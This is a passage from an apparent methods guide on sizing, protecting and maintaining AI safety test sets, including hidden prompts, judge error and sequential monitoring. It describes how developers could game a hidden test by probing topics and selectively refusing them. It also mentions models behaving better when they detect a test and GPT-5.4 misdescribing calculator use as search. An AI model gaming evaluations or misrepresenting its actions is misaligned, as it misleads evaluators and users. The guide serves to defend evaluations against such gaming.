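*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method for competitions in which teams submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their best scores. A team gets a new score only if it beats its previous best by a set margin, so it can't build on small improvements that came from luck. Suppose the method were applied to harm rates with a margin of 0.5 percentage points, and a developer's best rate so far was 2%. If the next version scored 1.8%, the Ladder would still report 2%. If it scored 1.4%, the Ladder would report 1.5%, because it also rounds scores to the nearest multiple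 of the margin.

Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard that used 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 submissions, the combined answer would be right on about 61% of the leaderboard's labels but only 50% of any others. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions on the ordinary leaderboard, but far more slowly on the Ladder, with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

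A developer could attack a safety test in a similar way by making the chatbot refuse a random half of all topics, checking the score and repeating this with other random halves. The scores would gradually reveal which topics led to failures in the hidden set. The developer could then block those topics and leave the rest of the chatbot unchanged.

The Ladder has two drawbacks for safety testing. It reports the best score so far, so if an update makes the chatbot more dangerous, the developer still sees the old score. The version that sets its own margin relies on an approximation that, according to Blum and Hardt, works poorly when error rates are close to zero, as harm rates often are. The Ladder is more useful for feedback during development than for deciding whether a particular chatbot is safe enough.

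### Limits on submissions and feedback

The simplest protection is to decide in advance how many versions each developer may submit, and to make the hidden set large enough for that number. If developers learn only whether a version passed, the number of prompts needed to rule out a harm rate p with up to k submissions is

n = ln(0.05/k) / ln(1 − p)

This works even if the developer adjusts each version after the last one fails. Every result before the first pass is "fail", so the results can lead to only one sequence of versions. If the developer receives a score instead, each possible score could lead to a different next version, and the hidden set has to give reliable results for all of them. The table applies the same reasoning to a score with ten possible values, one of which is a pass.

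| Versions each developer may submit | Hidden prompts needed to rule out 1%, pass or fail only | Hidden prompts needed with ten possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 459 | 1,185 |
| 20 | 597 | 4,464 |
| 100 | 757 | 21,954 |

The figures assume unrelated prompts and allow no failures. The last column is a worst case that few developers would come close to, but it shows how much detailed feedback can increase the number of hidden prompts needed. Passing or failing each of 12 hazards separately gives 4,096 possible results, far more than ten. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) takes the cautious approach of giving only yes or no answers.

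Developers shouldn't receive results for individual hidden prompts, since those results show exactly what to fix. They can study their failures on the practice set. They can receive the full hidden result, including the number of failures and cases, after they settle on a final version. If they later submit an improved version, the published result counts as feedback too.

The limit must apply to each developer, not each account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that, with the Ladder, the data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. If a company has ten accounts, the evaluation could need ten times as much hidden data to keep scores equally accurate.

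Ghosh and colleagues list a tight limit on evaluations among the safeguards that AILuminate v1.0 had not adopted. MLCommons relied partly on rules instead, such as one that forbids developers to study the topics in each hazard category and make their systems selectively refuse questions about them. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. Such rules are useful but hard to enforce against a developer who has kept whichever changes improved the score.

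Repeated scoring may do less damage in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which used separate data that the organisers had scored only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who act only on clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

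Those competitions are reassuring about ordinary development, but less so about safety tests, because when a test produces only two or three failures, fixing those failures can change a poor result into a clean one. The study also concerned repeated scoring, so it provides little evidence about prompts that enter training data. A modest limit on submissions seems sensible, and it is little burden to honest developers if they have a good practice set.

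### Who holds the hidden prompts

Many developers let outsiders use their models only through an online interface. To test such a model, the medical team has to send every hidden prompt to the developer's computers, where the developer could record it. Truong and colleagues point out that this makes an AI test harder to protect than a school exam, because each use of a prompt creates a complete copy that could end up in future training data.

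The strongest protection is to run the model on computers that the developer can't access. This is easy with open models, but many developers of closed models don't want to hand them over. The next best option is a contract that forbids the developer from recording the prompts or training on them, though the team may be unable to check compliance. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and runs the private SEAL leaderboards, also blocks models that may already have encountered its prompts.

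The team can also reveal fewer prompts at a time. If it has 12,000 hidden prompts and draws 1,000 at random for each test, a developer will have received about 35% of the set after five tests and 58% after ten. Each test is less precise, however. Finding no failures in 1,000 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, compared with 0.025% for all 12,000.

Whoever holds the hidden set should have no stake in the scores. Truong and colleagues worry that the training data Scale AI sells to clients may resemble its test questions, which could give those clients an advantage. They contrast this with face recognition tests run by NIST, a government agency that tests every company's software on the same secret data and publishes detailed reports. NIST often keeps the data secret even after a test ends.

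NIST is now trying a similar approach with AI models more generally through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, which it describes as a neutral third party (NIST, 2026). Organisations can give AITE unpublished datasets, and developers can volunteer models for testing on them. NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

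NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, which involve interpreting images of quantum devices (641 trials), human genetic data (10,000 trials) and public safety events (3,000 trials). AITE does not yet test the safety of chatbots. The programme began with results from a single model, and its first phase will accept very few outside models and tests. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Still, a programme like this could eventually hold the medical team's hidden prompts and run them for any developer who agreed to its rules.

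### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check hidden prompts for mistakes. A question might contain an impossible dose, or its scoring rule might count a correct warning as harmful. Someone would probably notice and report such an error in a public dataset, but in a hidden one it could affect scores for years.

AILuminate's practice and official sets came from the same random draw, so outsiders can estimate how common such errors are in the official set. If reviewers found mistakes in 12 (1%) of the 1,200 prompts that MLCommons first published, the 12,000 official prompts would probably contain about 120 faulty ones, and almost certainly between 70 and 210. That many faulty prompts could matter a great deal if the chatbots under test have harm rates of around 1%. Finding the actual errors would take independent reviewers who have access to the hidden set and promise to keep it confidential.

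Some researchers would rather publish everything. Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes nearly all its prompts, answers and scores so that anyone can repeat the tests and look for errors, though it withholds some medical items to protect patients' confidentiality. Supporters of this approach would deal with contamination by continually adding new prompts. Others argue that keeping the test items secret is the only way to get a meaningful score from models that can memorise so much.

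Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private, including its prompts, scoring rules and method of combining scores, and making its design public, including its purpose and the evidence for its validity. The College Board similarly keeps current questions secret for the SAT, an American university admissions exam, but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

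Hiding a safety test's scoring rule goes too far because, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of scorers showed, a harm rate means little to someone who doesn't know what counted as harmful. AILuminate strikes a better balance by publishing its hazard definitions and its guidance for human raters while hiding the official prompts and the exact judge. The medical team could do the same and also publish the number of hidden templates, the number of prompts per hazard, how it divided the dataset, and how many times each developer has received a score.

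## What to require of a provisional and of a production release

In April 2024, MLCommons published version 0.5 of its AI Safety Benchmark, the predecessor of AILuminate. It had 43,090 prompts, nearly twice as many as AILuminate v1.0. But Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that it "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". They released it to show their approach and invite comments, and they didn't name the 13 models they had tested. With v1.0, MLCommons published grades for named systems from companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

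| | v0.5 (provisional) | AILuminate v1.0 (production) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards tested | 7 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090, built from 725 phrases | 24,000, with 2,000 per hazard |
| Who wrote them | One team of AI safety experts | Three outside suppliers |
| Judge | One public model, LlamaGuard | A secret combination of several models |
| Published check of the judge | 1,320 answers, each labelled by three people | No error rates |
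| Hidden prompts | None | 12,000 |
| Systems named | No | Yes |
| Stated use | Trial and comment | Decisions to release, buy or permit a system |

The large number of prompts in v0.5 is misleading because its writers used templates to turn short phrases, such as "make a bomb", into questions and statements. Each hazard had only 90 to 120 phrases. Hate accounted for 27,250 of the prompts, mainly because the templates also inserted the names of many groups. As with templates, it is more cautious to count phrases than prompts, and no failures on 100 phrases would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

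The judge, LlamaGuard, was a bigger problem. It flagged 27,045 of the 560,170 answers and passed the rest. People then labelled 660 answers from each group and found that 358 of the flagged answers and 88 of the passed ones were harmful. Vidgen and colleagues estimated that LlamaGuard classified about 86% of all answers correctly, and considered that good enough for v0.5.

By the same counts, LlamaGuard appears to have missed most of the harmful answers. If 13% of all the passed answers were harmful, as in the sample, it missed about 71,000 harmful answers and caught about 14,700, a sensitivity of 17%. This estimate is rough because the passed answers in the sample came from the same mix of models and hazards as the flagged ones, and that mix probably over-represented unsafe models. Even if the true share was a fifth of 13%, LlamaGuard missed about half the harmful answers.

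Readers can't do this calculation for v1.0, although people are meant to rely on its scores. It would make more sense for the production version to disclose more about its judge than the provisional version does.

Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall v1.0 grade to help nontechnical users with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system. They also warn that the margin of error around a result can span several grades. In one respect v1.0 is more lenient than v0.5. It pools the answers for all hazards, while v0.5 gave each system the grade of its worst hazard. Suppose the reference system fails on 1% of prompts for every hazard, and a chatbot fails on 0.2% for 11 hazards and 3.5% for the twelfth. The chatbot's average is just under 0.5%, so it gets "Very Good" overall despite a "Poor" on the twelfth hazard.

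The documentation for a production release also has to specify which claims the scores support. Under AILuminate v1.0's rules, health advice passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. A chatbot could get a top grade on that hazard while recommending dangerous doses, so the medical team can't use AILuminate in place of its own dataset.

MLCommons is treating its jailbreak benchmark much as it treated v0.5. In June 2026, it still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a v0.5 draft, with no v1.0 available. Its policy for benchmarks in development is to focus on open-weight models and not name them in the report. That seems wise, since people will use a ranking of named systems to make decisions regardless of any caveats.

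### What a provisional release is for

A provisional release is for finding bad items and measuring what the team needs to know to plan the production release. The medical team can publish its 600 prompts and its scoring rule, then run the prompts on several chatbots, including weak ones that will fail often enough to be informative.

The results will show which prompts someone should read. If the weak chatbots pass a prompt and the strong ones fail it, the scoring rule may penalise correct but detailed answers. If two pharmacists disagree about most answers to a prompt, the prompt may leave out something essential, such as the patient's age.

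Outside comments are most useful if they cover the rules that the production release will use. MLCommons asked for comments on v0.5, but Ghosh and colleagues list the lack of a public comment period among the limitations of v1.0.

The team can use the trial's estimates of correlation, judge error, rater agreement and differences between suppliers to work out how many templates, labels and suppliers the production release needs, and whether to rewrite its rule or replace its judge.

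The production release then needs new templates, because developers will have seen the old ones and the team will have adjusted its rule and judge to suit them.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the number of cases

An upper bound of 1% doesn't tell a hospital whether it has enough evidence to deploy a chatbot. That also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur builds this into the number of cases by comparing two possibilities: the chatbot is unsafe, with a harm rate of p, or it is acceptable, with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n unrelated cases is

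Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the unsafe chatbot divided by the chance of one from the acceptable chatbot. For 600 cases and a p of 1%, the ratio is about 0.049, so a clean result is about 20 times as likely from the acceptable chatbot as from the unsafe one.

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the chatbot is unsafe. Multiplying them by Λ gives the odds after a clean result. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe chatbot divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Deploying has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are no more than 1/L, so the likelihood ratio has to be no higher than

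τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

If deploying an unsafe chatbot is 100 times as costly as a needless delay, and the two possibilities start out equally likely, τ is 0.01. A clean result on 600 cases isn't enough. The number required is

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]

| L, with even prior odds | Cases if the unsafe rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
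| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1,000 | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

At a harm rate of 1%, making L ten times as large adds only 457 cases, whereas dividing the harm rate by ten multiplies the number of cases by about ten. People who disagree about exactly how serious a mistake is may therefore still agree on a rough number of cases, provided they agree on which harm rate is unsafe.

The prior odds are easier to abuse. A developer can cut the required number of cases from 915 to 478 by saying there is only one chance in ten that its chatbot is unsafe. Even odds seem a sensible default unless the developer can publish evidence that the chatbot is more likely to be safe than unsafe.

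If the acceptable rate is a tenth of the unsafe rate instead of half, 509 cases are enough. That is reasonable for a chatbot with a very good record, but the team has to choose the rate before the test.

A chatbot can meet the standard despite some failures, and many good ones will have at least one. Over 915 cases, a chatbot with a harm rate of 0.5% would have no failures only 1% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% only 40% of the time. Each failure roughly doubles the likelihood ratio, and about 138 extra cases with no failures offset that increase.

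Under this rule the team can keep adding fresh, unrelated prompts until the ratio reaches τ. Adding prompts after a bad result doesn't weaken the guarantee, unlike with the upper bound. By a standard result on sequential testing, a chatbot with a harm rate of 1% would reach a ratio of 0.01 at most 1% of the time, however long the team continued. A chatbot with a rate of 0.1% would need about 1,060 cases on average to reach that ratio, and one with a rate of 0.5% would need about 3,000.

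### When the number is unaffordable

Few teams can write 9,204 unrelated cases for one hazard. A team that can't should claim less or look for other evidence.

The team could claim less by publishing the highest L that the result supports, which is 1 / (Λ × prior odds). At even odds, a clean result on 600 unrelated cases supports ruling out a 1% harm rate if L is at most about 20. That may be enough for a chatbot that advises on minor rashes. The team could also limit its claim to one hazard or one group of users, or report only the upper bound and leave the decision to others.

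Other evidence can require much less testing if it separates safe systems from unsafe ones well. In Kaur's invented example, an expert attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If three independent campaigns all failed, the likelihood ratio would fall below 0.01. To be independent, the campaigns would need different experts who didn't share what they had learned.

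An attack that works on nearly every system is much less informative. If a campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, it would take 12 failed campaigns to reach the same ratio. The team therefore needs to know how often the attack works on acceptable models as well as on a known unsafe one. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a well-measured campaign will overstate the evidence that the model is acceptable.

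Removing a danger is sometimes easier than measuring it. For example, the developer could have the chatbot pass every question about a possible overdose to a pharmacist, and the team would then need to test only whether the chatbot recognises such questions. If a harm may be too rare for any practical test to detect, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it is relying on.

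### What official guidance requires

Official guidance mostly describes good practice without giving minimum numbers. In January 2026, NIST published an initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, and took comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary, and NIST calls them preliminary. NIST's announcement of the draft gives no minimum number of cases, raters or hidden items. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. In November, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment by 22 February.

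The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network recommends power analysis and checking automated judges against human labels on a "representative sample", but it doesn't say how large the sample should be. For rare harms, such a sample would usually contain too few harmful answers to measure the judge's sensitivity.

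Most safety datasets also fall outside the document's scope, which is running existing tests, mainly of what models can do. The document leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret results, attempts to bypass safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The Network says it is still an open question which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize.

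The Network reports that Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound for the conditions tested), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. The Network mentions no number of cases for these requirements. A developer still has to work out how many it needs and explain why.

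China's standard, with its 2,000 questions, remains the main exception, but it doesn't adjust its numbers to how rare or serious a harm is.

### Proposed requirements

The requirements below are this reference's proposal, and no official body has adopted them. The production column assumes an L of 100 and even prior odds. A team with different assumptions should recalculate the number of cases.

| | Provisional release | Production release |
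|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5 templates per hazard and 60 in all, with at least two variants each | Per hazard, 915 unrelated cases to rule out a harm rate of 1%, or 9,204 for 0.1% |
| Independent sources | 1 at publication, 3 by the end of the trial | 5 |
| Double-labelled answers | 140, about half of them harmful | 550, about half of them harmful, plus 300 ordinary answers |
| Agreement between raters | No pass mark | The claim holds even if every unsettled dispute counts as harmful. A kappa below 0.80 on the balanced sample means rewriting the rule |
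| Checking the judge | 35 harmful and 380 harmless answers | 140 harmful answers per hazard, and people read every flagged answer |
| Hidden set | None | Every case that counts towards the claim |
| Disclosure | A warning not to use the scores for decisions, the known faults, all labels and no system names | Failures and cases per hazard, number of templates, correlation, rater and judge error counts, L, prior odds and supported uses |

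**Cases.** Sixty templates have a 95% chance of including at least one with a flaw that affects one template in 20. Five templates for a hazard have a 97% chance of including at least one with a flaw that affects half of that hazard's templates. The team needs at least two variants of each template to estimate how similar the variants are. The production numbers come from the formula for τ and assume no failures.

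**Sources.** A team can start a trial with its own prompts, because the trial is meant to find their weaknesses. A provisional release needs three sources and a production release needs five. These figures come from the earlier comparison of supplier numbers, in which three was a sensible starting point and five halved the margin. AILuminate v1.0 had three, so it would not meet the production requirement.

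**Labels and agreement.** The balanced samples of 140 and 550 answers give the earlier margins of 0.10 and 0.05 around a kappa of 0.80. The 300 ordinary answers are a check on the whole process. If 1% of ordinary answers were harmful, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

The 0.80 level is a warning sign, not proof of good labels. On a balanced sample, it means the raters agree on 90% of answers. If their mistakes are unrelated and equally common, each rater is wrong about 5% of the time, which is far too often for one rater's labels to support a claim about a 1% harm rate. The claim therefore also has to hold when the disputed labels are taken into account.

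**Judge.** The numbers of harmful answers give the earlier margins for the judge's sensitivity, 10 percentage points in the trial and 5 in production. In the trial, 380 harmless answers are enough to measure a specificity of about 99% to within one point, which shows how many false flags to expect. If people read every flagged answer in the production test, false flags take up their time but don't raise the measured harm rate.

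**Hidden set.** Everything in a provisional release can be public, as long as the production release uses new templates. A production release also needs a separate practice set, and its hidden set must be larger if developers can submit several versions.

Kaur proposes a disclosure form with 22 entries for each hazard and each model, including the number of answers per prompt and the smallest difference the test was designed to detect. Developers already have most of this information when they run a test. The entry on supported uses matters most to a buyer, who may otherwise assume that a good grade covers every use.

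### Applying the table to the medical dataset

The 600 medical prompts, with five templates for each of 12 hazards, are enough for a provisional release. They all come from one group, so the team asks a patients' charity and a security firm to write more during the trial.

Even if the chatbot passes every prompt, that is not enough for a production release. If the intra-cluster correlation is 0.15, as in the earlier pilot, the beta-binomial model gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.16 for a clean result at a harm rate of 1%, compared with 0.049 if there were no correlation. At even prior odds, this supports deployment only if giving patients an unsafe chatbot is no more than about six times as bad as a needless delay. For a single hazard, the ratio is about 0.86, so the test barely changes the odds.

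The team should therefore publish the 600 prompts as a provisional release, and no hospital should use the results to approve a chatbot.

Suppose a maternity hospital wants to use the chatbot for questions about medicines in pregnancy. The hospital considers a 1% harm rate unsafe and sets L at 100. During the trial, the team collects 140 harmful answers on this subject from weaker chatbots, and the judge flags 126 of them. The judge's sensitivity is about 90% but could be as low as 85%, so the team plans for 85%.

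With two variants per template, the team needs about 583 new templates, or 1,166 hidden prompts, if the chatbot gives no harmful answers. Each failure would require about 90 more templates. The team orders 700, with 140 from each of five suppliers, which is enough to allow for one failure. At $20 each, the templates cost $14,000. Doing the same for all 12 hazards would cost $168,000 before labelling.

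The team therefore plans a production release only for medicines in pregnancy and keeps the other 11 hazards provisional. If the chatbot passes, the hospital can use the result for questions about pregnancy but can't assume the chatbot is safe for a patient asking about an overdose.

For fatal overdoses, the team considers even a 0.1% harm rate unsafe. It can't afford more than 9,000 unrelated cases, so it doesn't claim that the rate is low enough. It recommends that the chatbot pass these questions to a pharmacist and asks independent experts to try to bypass that safeguard.

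### The objection that fixed numbers invite box-ticking

A table like this could make safety datasets worse, because a team can meet its numbers without improving the data. A team that needs 915 cases can have a language model write them in an afternoon, find five suppliers who all work from the same list of dangers, and raise kappa by dropping every difficult answer. A buyer may then trust the dataset more than one with 100 excellent questions. The Network similarly warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards whatever is easiest for a machine to score.

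The table is meant to make such shortcuts harder by counting unrelated cases instead of prompts, requiring independent sources and counting unsettled disputes as harmful. Its numbers also follow from stated assumptions, so a team that thinks 915 is too many can argue for a lower L or different prior odds, and a hospital can reject the argument. If the requirement were only "a sufficiently large sample", the team could choose whatever size fit its budget.

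A checklist without numbers has the same weakness. Ghosh and colleagues publish one for AILuminate v1.0 that lists ways the benchmark could fail and which protections MLCommons had adopted. They admit, for example, that MLCommons hadn't searched the web for the benchmark's prompts or prominently stated that the prompts cover little of what users might ask. This is unusually candid, but readers can't tell from the checklist how much either gap could change a grade.

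The objection is still partly right, because no number can measure whether the questions are good. Anyone who counted only prompts would have thought v0.5, with 43,090 of them, was more than large enough. Before a production release, someone who knows the subject has to read a random sample of the cases, and should be able to block the release even if the dataset meets every number in the table.

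## What to check after the dataset is released and the system deployed

A dataset that meets every requirement at its production release can become unreliable later. Suppose the medical team publishes its results on medicines in pregnancy, and a year later regulators warn pregnant women against an epilepsy drug that was previously allowed. The scoring rule now passes answers that could harm a baby. By then the pharmacists who labelled the first answers may have left, and the company that provides the judge model may have replaced it.

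Few safety datasets seem to get much attention after publication. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and classed 137 (70%) as having stale code repositories and 96 (49%) as having stale datasets on Hugging Face. A stale dataset may be fine if it needs no changes, but errors in a popular one can affect a lot of work. AdvBench, for example, has more than 2,600 citations.

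### Errors, versions and old scores

The team should keep a public log of faulty prompts, giving the date, the fault, the decision and the results affected. For a hidden prompt, the log can describe the fault without quoting the prompt.

Developers' complaints are a biased source of corrections. A developer will report a prompt if the scoring rule wrongly failed its chatbot, but has little reason to report one that its chatbot wrongly passed. Suppose the scoring is too strict on ten of the 1,400 pregnancy prompts and too lenient on another ten. Correcting only the strict ones could lower a chatbot's harm rate by 0.7 percentage points while dangerous answers to the other ten still pass. Whenever someone reports a prompt, the team should also check a few randomly chosen prompts that chatbots passed.

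Any change that could alter a score needs a new version number, and each published result should give the versions of the dataset, the judge and the chatbot. Otherwise readers will compare scores that don't measure the same thing. Suppose one chatbot scores 0.8% in March and another scores 1.4% in September, after the team has switched to a stricter judge. The second chatbot looks worse, but if the new judge gives the first chatbot's March answers 1.5%, there is no evidence that the second is worse.

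Rescoring old answers takes little effort if the team has kept them all. Adding prompts is harder because the old chatbots have to answer them too, and developers may have withdrawn those chatbots. In that case, the team can compare old and new chatbots only on the prompts that both versions of the dataset share.

Human raters' standards can also drift. Twice a year, the team could have its current raters relabel 140 old answers, half originally labelled harmful, without seeing the old labels. Suppose the raters now call 12 of the "harmless" answers harmful and 2 of the "harmful" ones harmless. If their standard hadn't changed, changes in either direction would be about equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only 1.3% of the time. The raters have probably become stricter, so the team needs to find out why and relabel the answers behind its published claims.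 A split of 7 to 7 would instead suggest carelessness or an unclear rule.

### When to retire a dataset

There are no established norms for retiring safety benchmarks, according to *Between Rigor and Reality*. Benchmarks have no equivalent of the deprecation notices that warn users when a version of a software library is going out of use. Developers may not even know whom to warn, and one interviewed for the study didn't know whether anyone was using their benchmark.

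It makes sense to choose the signs for retirement before release, when nobody yet has a favourite result to protect.

| Sign | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every system passes | Whether an old model with known faults still fails | If it fails, stop ranking systems but keep testing against the limit. If it passes, retire the dataset |
| Practice scores are much better than hidden ones | Whether chance could explain the gap | Stop using practice scores as evidence |
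| Hidden scores are much better than scores on fresh reserve prompts | The same | Retire the hidden set and write new templates |
| Raters no longer agree | Whether clearer instructions restore agreement | If they don't, withdraw the claims that depend on the disputed labels |

If nearly every system passes, the dataset can no longer show which is safest. It may still help show that a system's harm rate is below 1%, since a good chatbot should pass that kind of test. But the systems may be passing because developers have learned the prompts, so the team also needs to test them on new ones.

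A retired dataset should stay available, with a notice giving the reason and the date, so that others can check old results.

### Sampling real conversations

Even a well-maintained dataset can't show how patients will use the chatbot. Suppose hospitals across a country now use it for questions about medicines in pregnancy, and patients have 200,000 conversations with it a month. The simplest check is to have people read a random sample of these conversations. Each conversation has the same chance of being selected, so the share of harmful ones in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

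A random sample will contain few examples of a rare harm. The team can find more by reading a larger share of the conversations that an automated judge flags than of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the month | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |
| Conversations people read | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
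| Harmful ones they find | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Conversations each one represents | 4 | 132 | |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 200 | 132 | 332 |

The estimated rate is 332 out of 200,000, or about 0.17%. Without weights, the estimate would be 51 out of 2,000, or 2.6%, about 15 times too high.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the single harmful conversation found in the unflagged group. With one found in a sample of 1,500, the group's 198,000 conversations could include about 3 to 735 harmful ones, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.47%. A simple random sample of 2,000 would probably have contained about three harmful conversations, giving a range of 0.03% to 0.44%. Oversampling therefore did not lower the upper limit here, but it gave the team 51 harmful conversations to learn from instead of about three.

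If the team only wanted the most precise estimate of the rate, it should have read fewer flagged conversations. Neyman allocation, a standard method, divides the reading in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. In this example, that means reading about 210 flagged conversations and 1,790 unflagged ones.

The team also has to use the same unit when it compares real use with the test. Answers were scored individually in the test, but in the table a conversation counts as harmful if any answer in it breaks the rule. If conversations contain four answers on average and each harmful conversation contains only one harmful answer, the rate per answer is about 0.04%. If a judge does any of the final labelling, the team has to correct for the judge's errors too.

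A harm rate in deployment well above the test's upper bound would suggest that the test prompts missed something important. The team could then compare the test prompts with real conversations by topic, language and length to find what was missing.

### OpenAI's mental health estimates

The choice of unit greatly affects some of the best-known figures from real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT encounters people in distress.

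| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide also covers suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Even 0.07% is 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. These figures estimate how often users show such signs, not how often ChatGPT responds badly.

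OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially, and notes that for such rare events, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. If a detector wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, the measured rate would be 0.01% even if no message showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't give the detector's error rates.

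Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, so this doesn't show how reliable the prevalence estimates are. If each clinician had called half the responses undesirable, kappa would be only 0.42 to 0.54.

OpenAI published both test results and estimates from real use for the same update to its GPT-5 model. Each test had more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

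| Area | Responses that broke the guidelines on the test, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly showed an improvement in all three areas, though they overstated it in two. The failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable because its tools will change. One remedy, where privacy rules allow, is to keep a sample of old conversations and rescore it with each new tool.

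### Checking forecasts against what happened

A stronger check is to predict harm rates before deployment and publish how the predictions turned out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge labelled these replies, and the share it labelled bad was the forecast. After deployment, the same judge labelled the new model's real replies for comparison.

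OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

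For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of bad behaviour. In its summary, OpenAI emphasises the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the forecasts were closer for 8 of those. But nobody knows before deployment which rates will change that much, and choosing them afterwards favours any method over one that predicts no change.

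The researchers registered only their first set of forecasts before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a new set after the release, but before looking at the real rates. Another limitation is that the same judge produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so both would omit any type of harm it misses.

Still, publishing the comparison is good practice because it lets outsiders judge how far to trust the next forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also has a section on forecasting with this method. The medical team could similarly predict a harm rate for each new version of the chatbot, and should always check whether its forecast is more accurate than using last month's rate as the prediction.

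Teams without access to private conversations can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates. For behaviour connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other behaviour.

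### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

Harm rates can also change between versions. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within a single deployment than between one model and its successor, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep checking, but checking often creates a statistical problem.

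Suppose the hospital reads 500 random conversations a week and considers a harm rate of 0.1% acceptable and 0.4% alarming. It raises an alarm whenever it finds three or more harmful conversations in a week. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is only 1.4% in any given week, but the chance of at least one over 52 weeks is 53%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may well ignore a real one.

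Even if the hospital pools all its results so far, applying an ordinary 5% test at every check raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. The chance is about 19% with ten equally spaced checks and about 32% with 50.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The hospital keeps a running score that starts at 1. For each harmful conversation, it multiplies the score by

0.4% / 0.1% = 4

and for each harmless one by

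99.6% / 99.9% = 0.997

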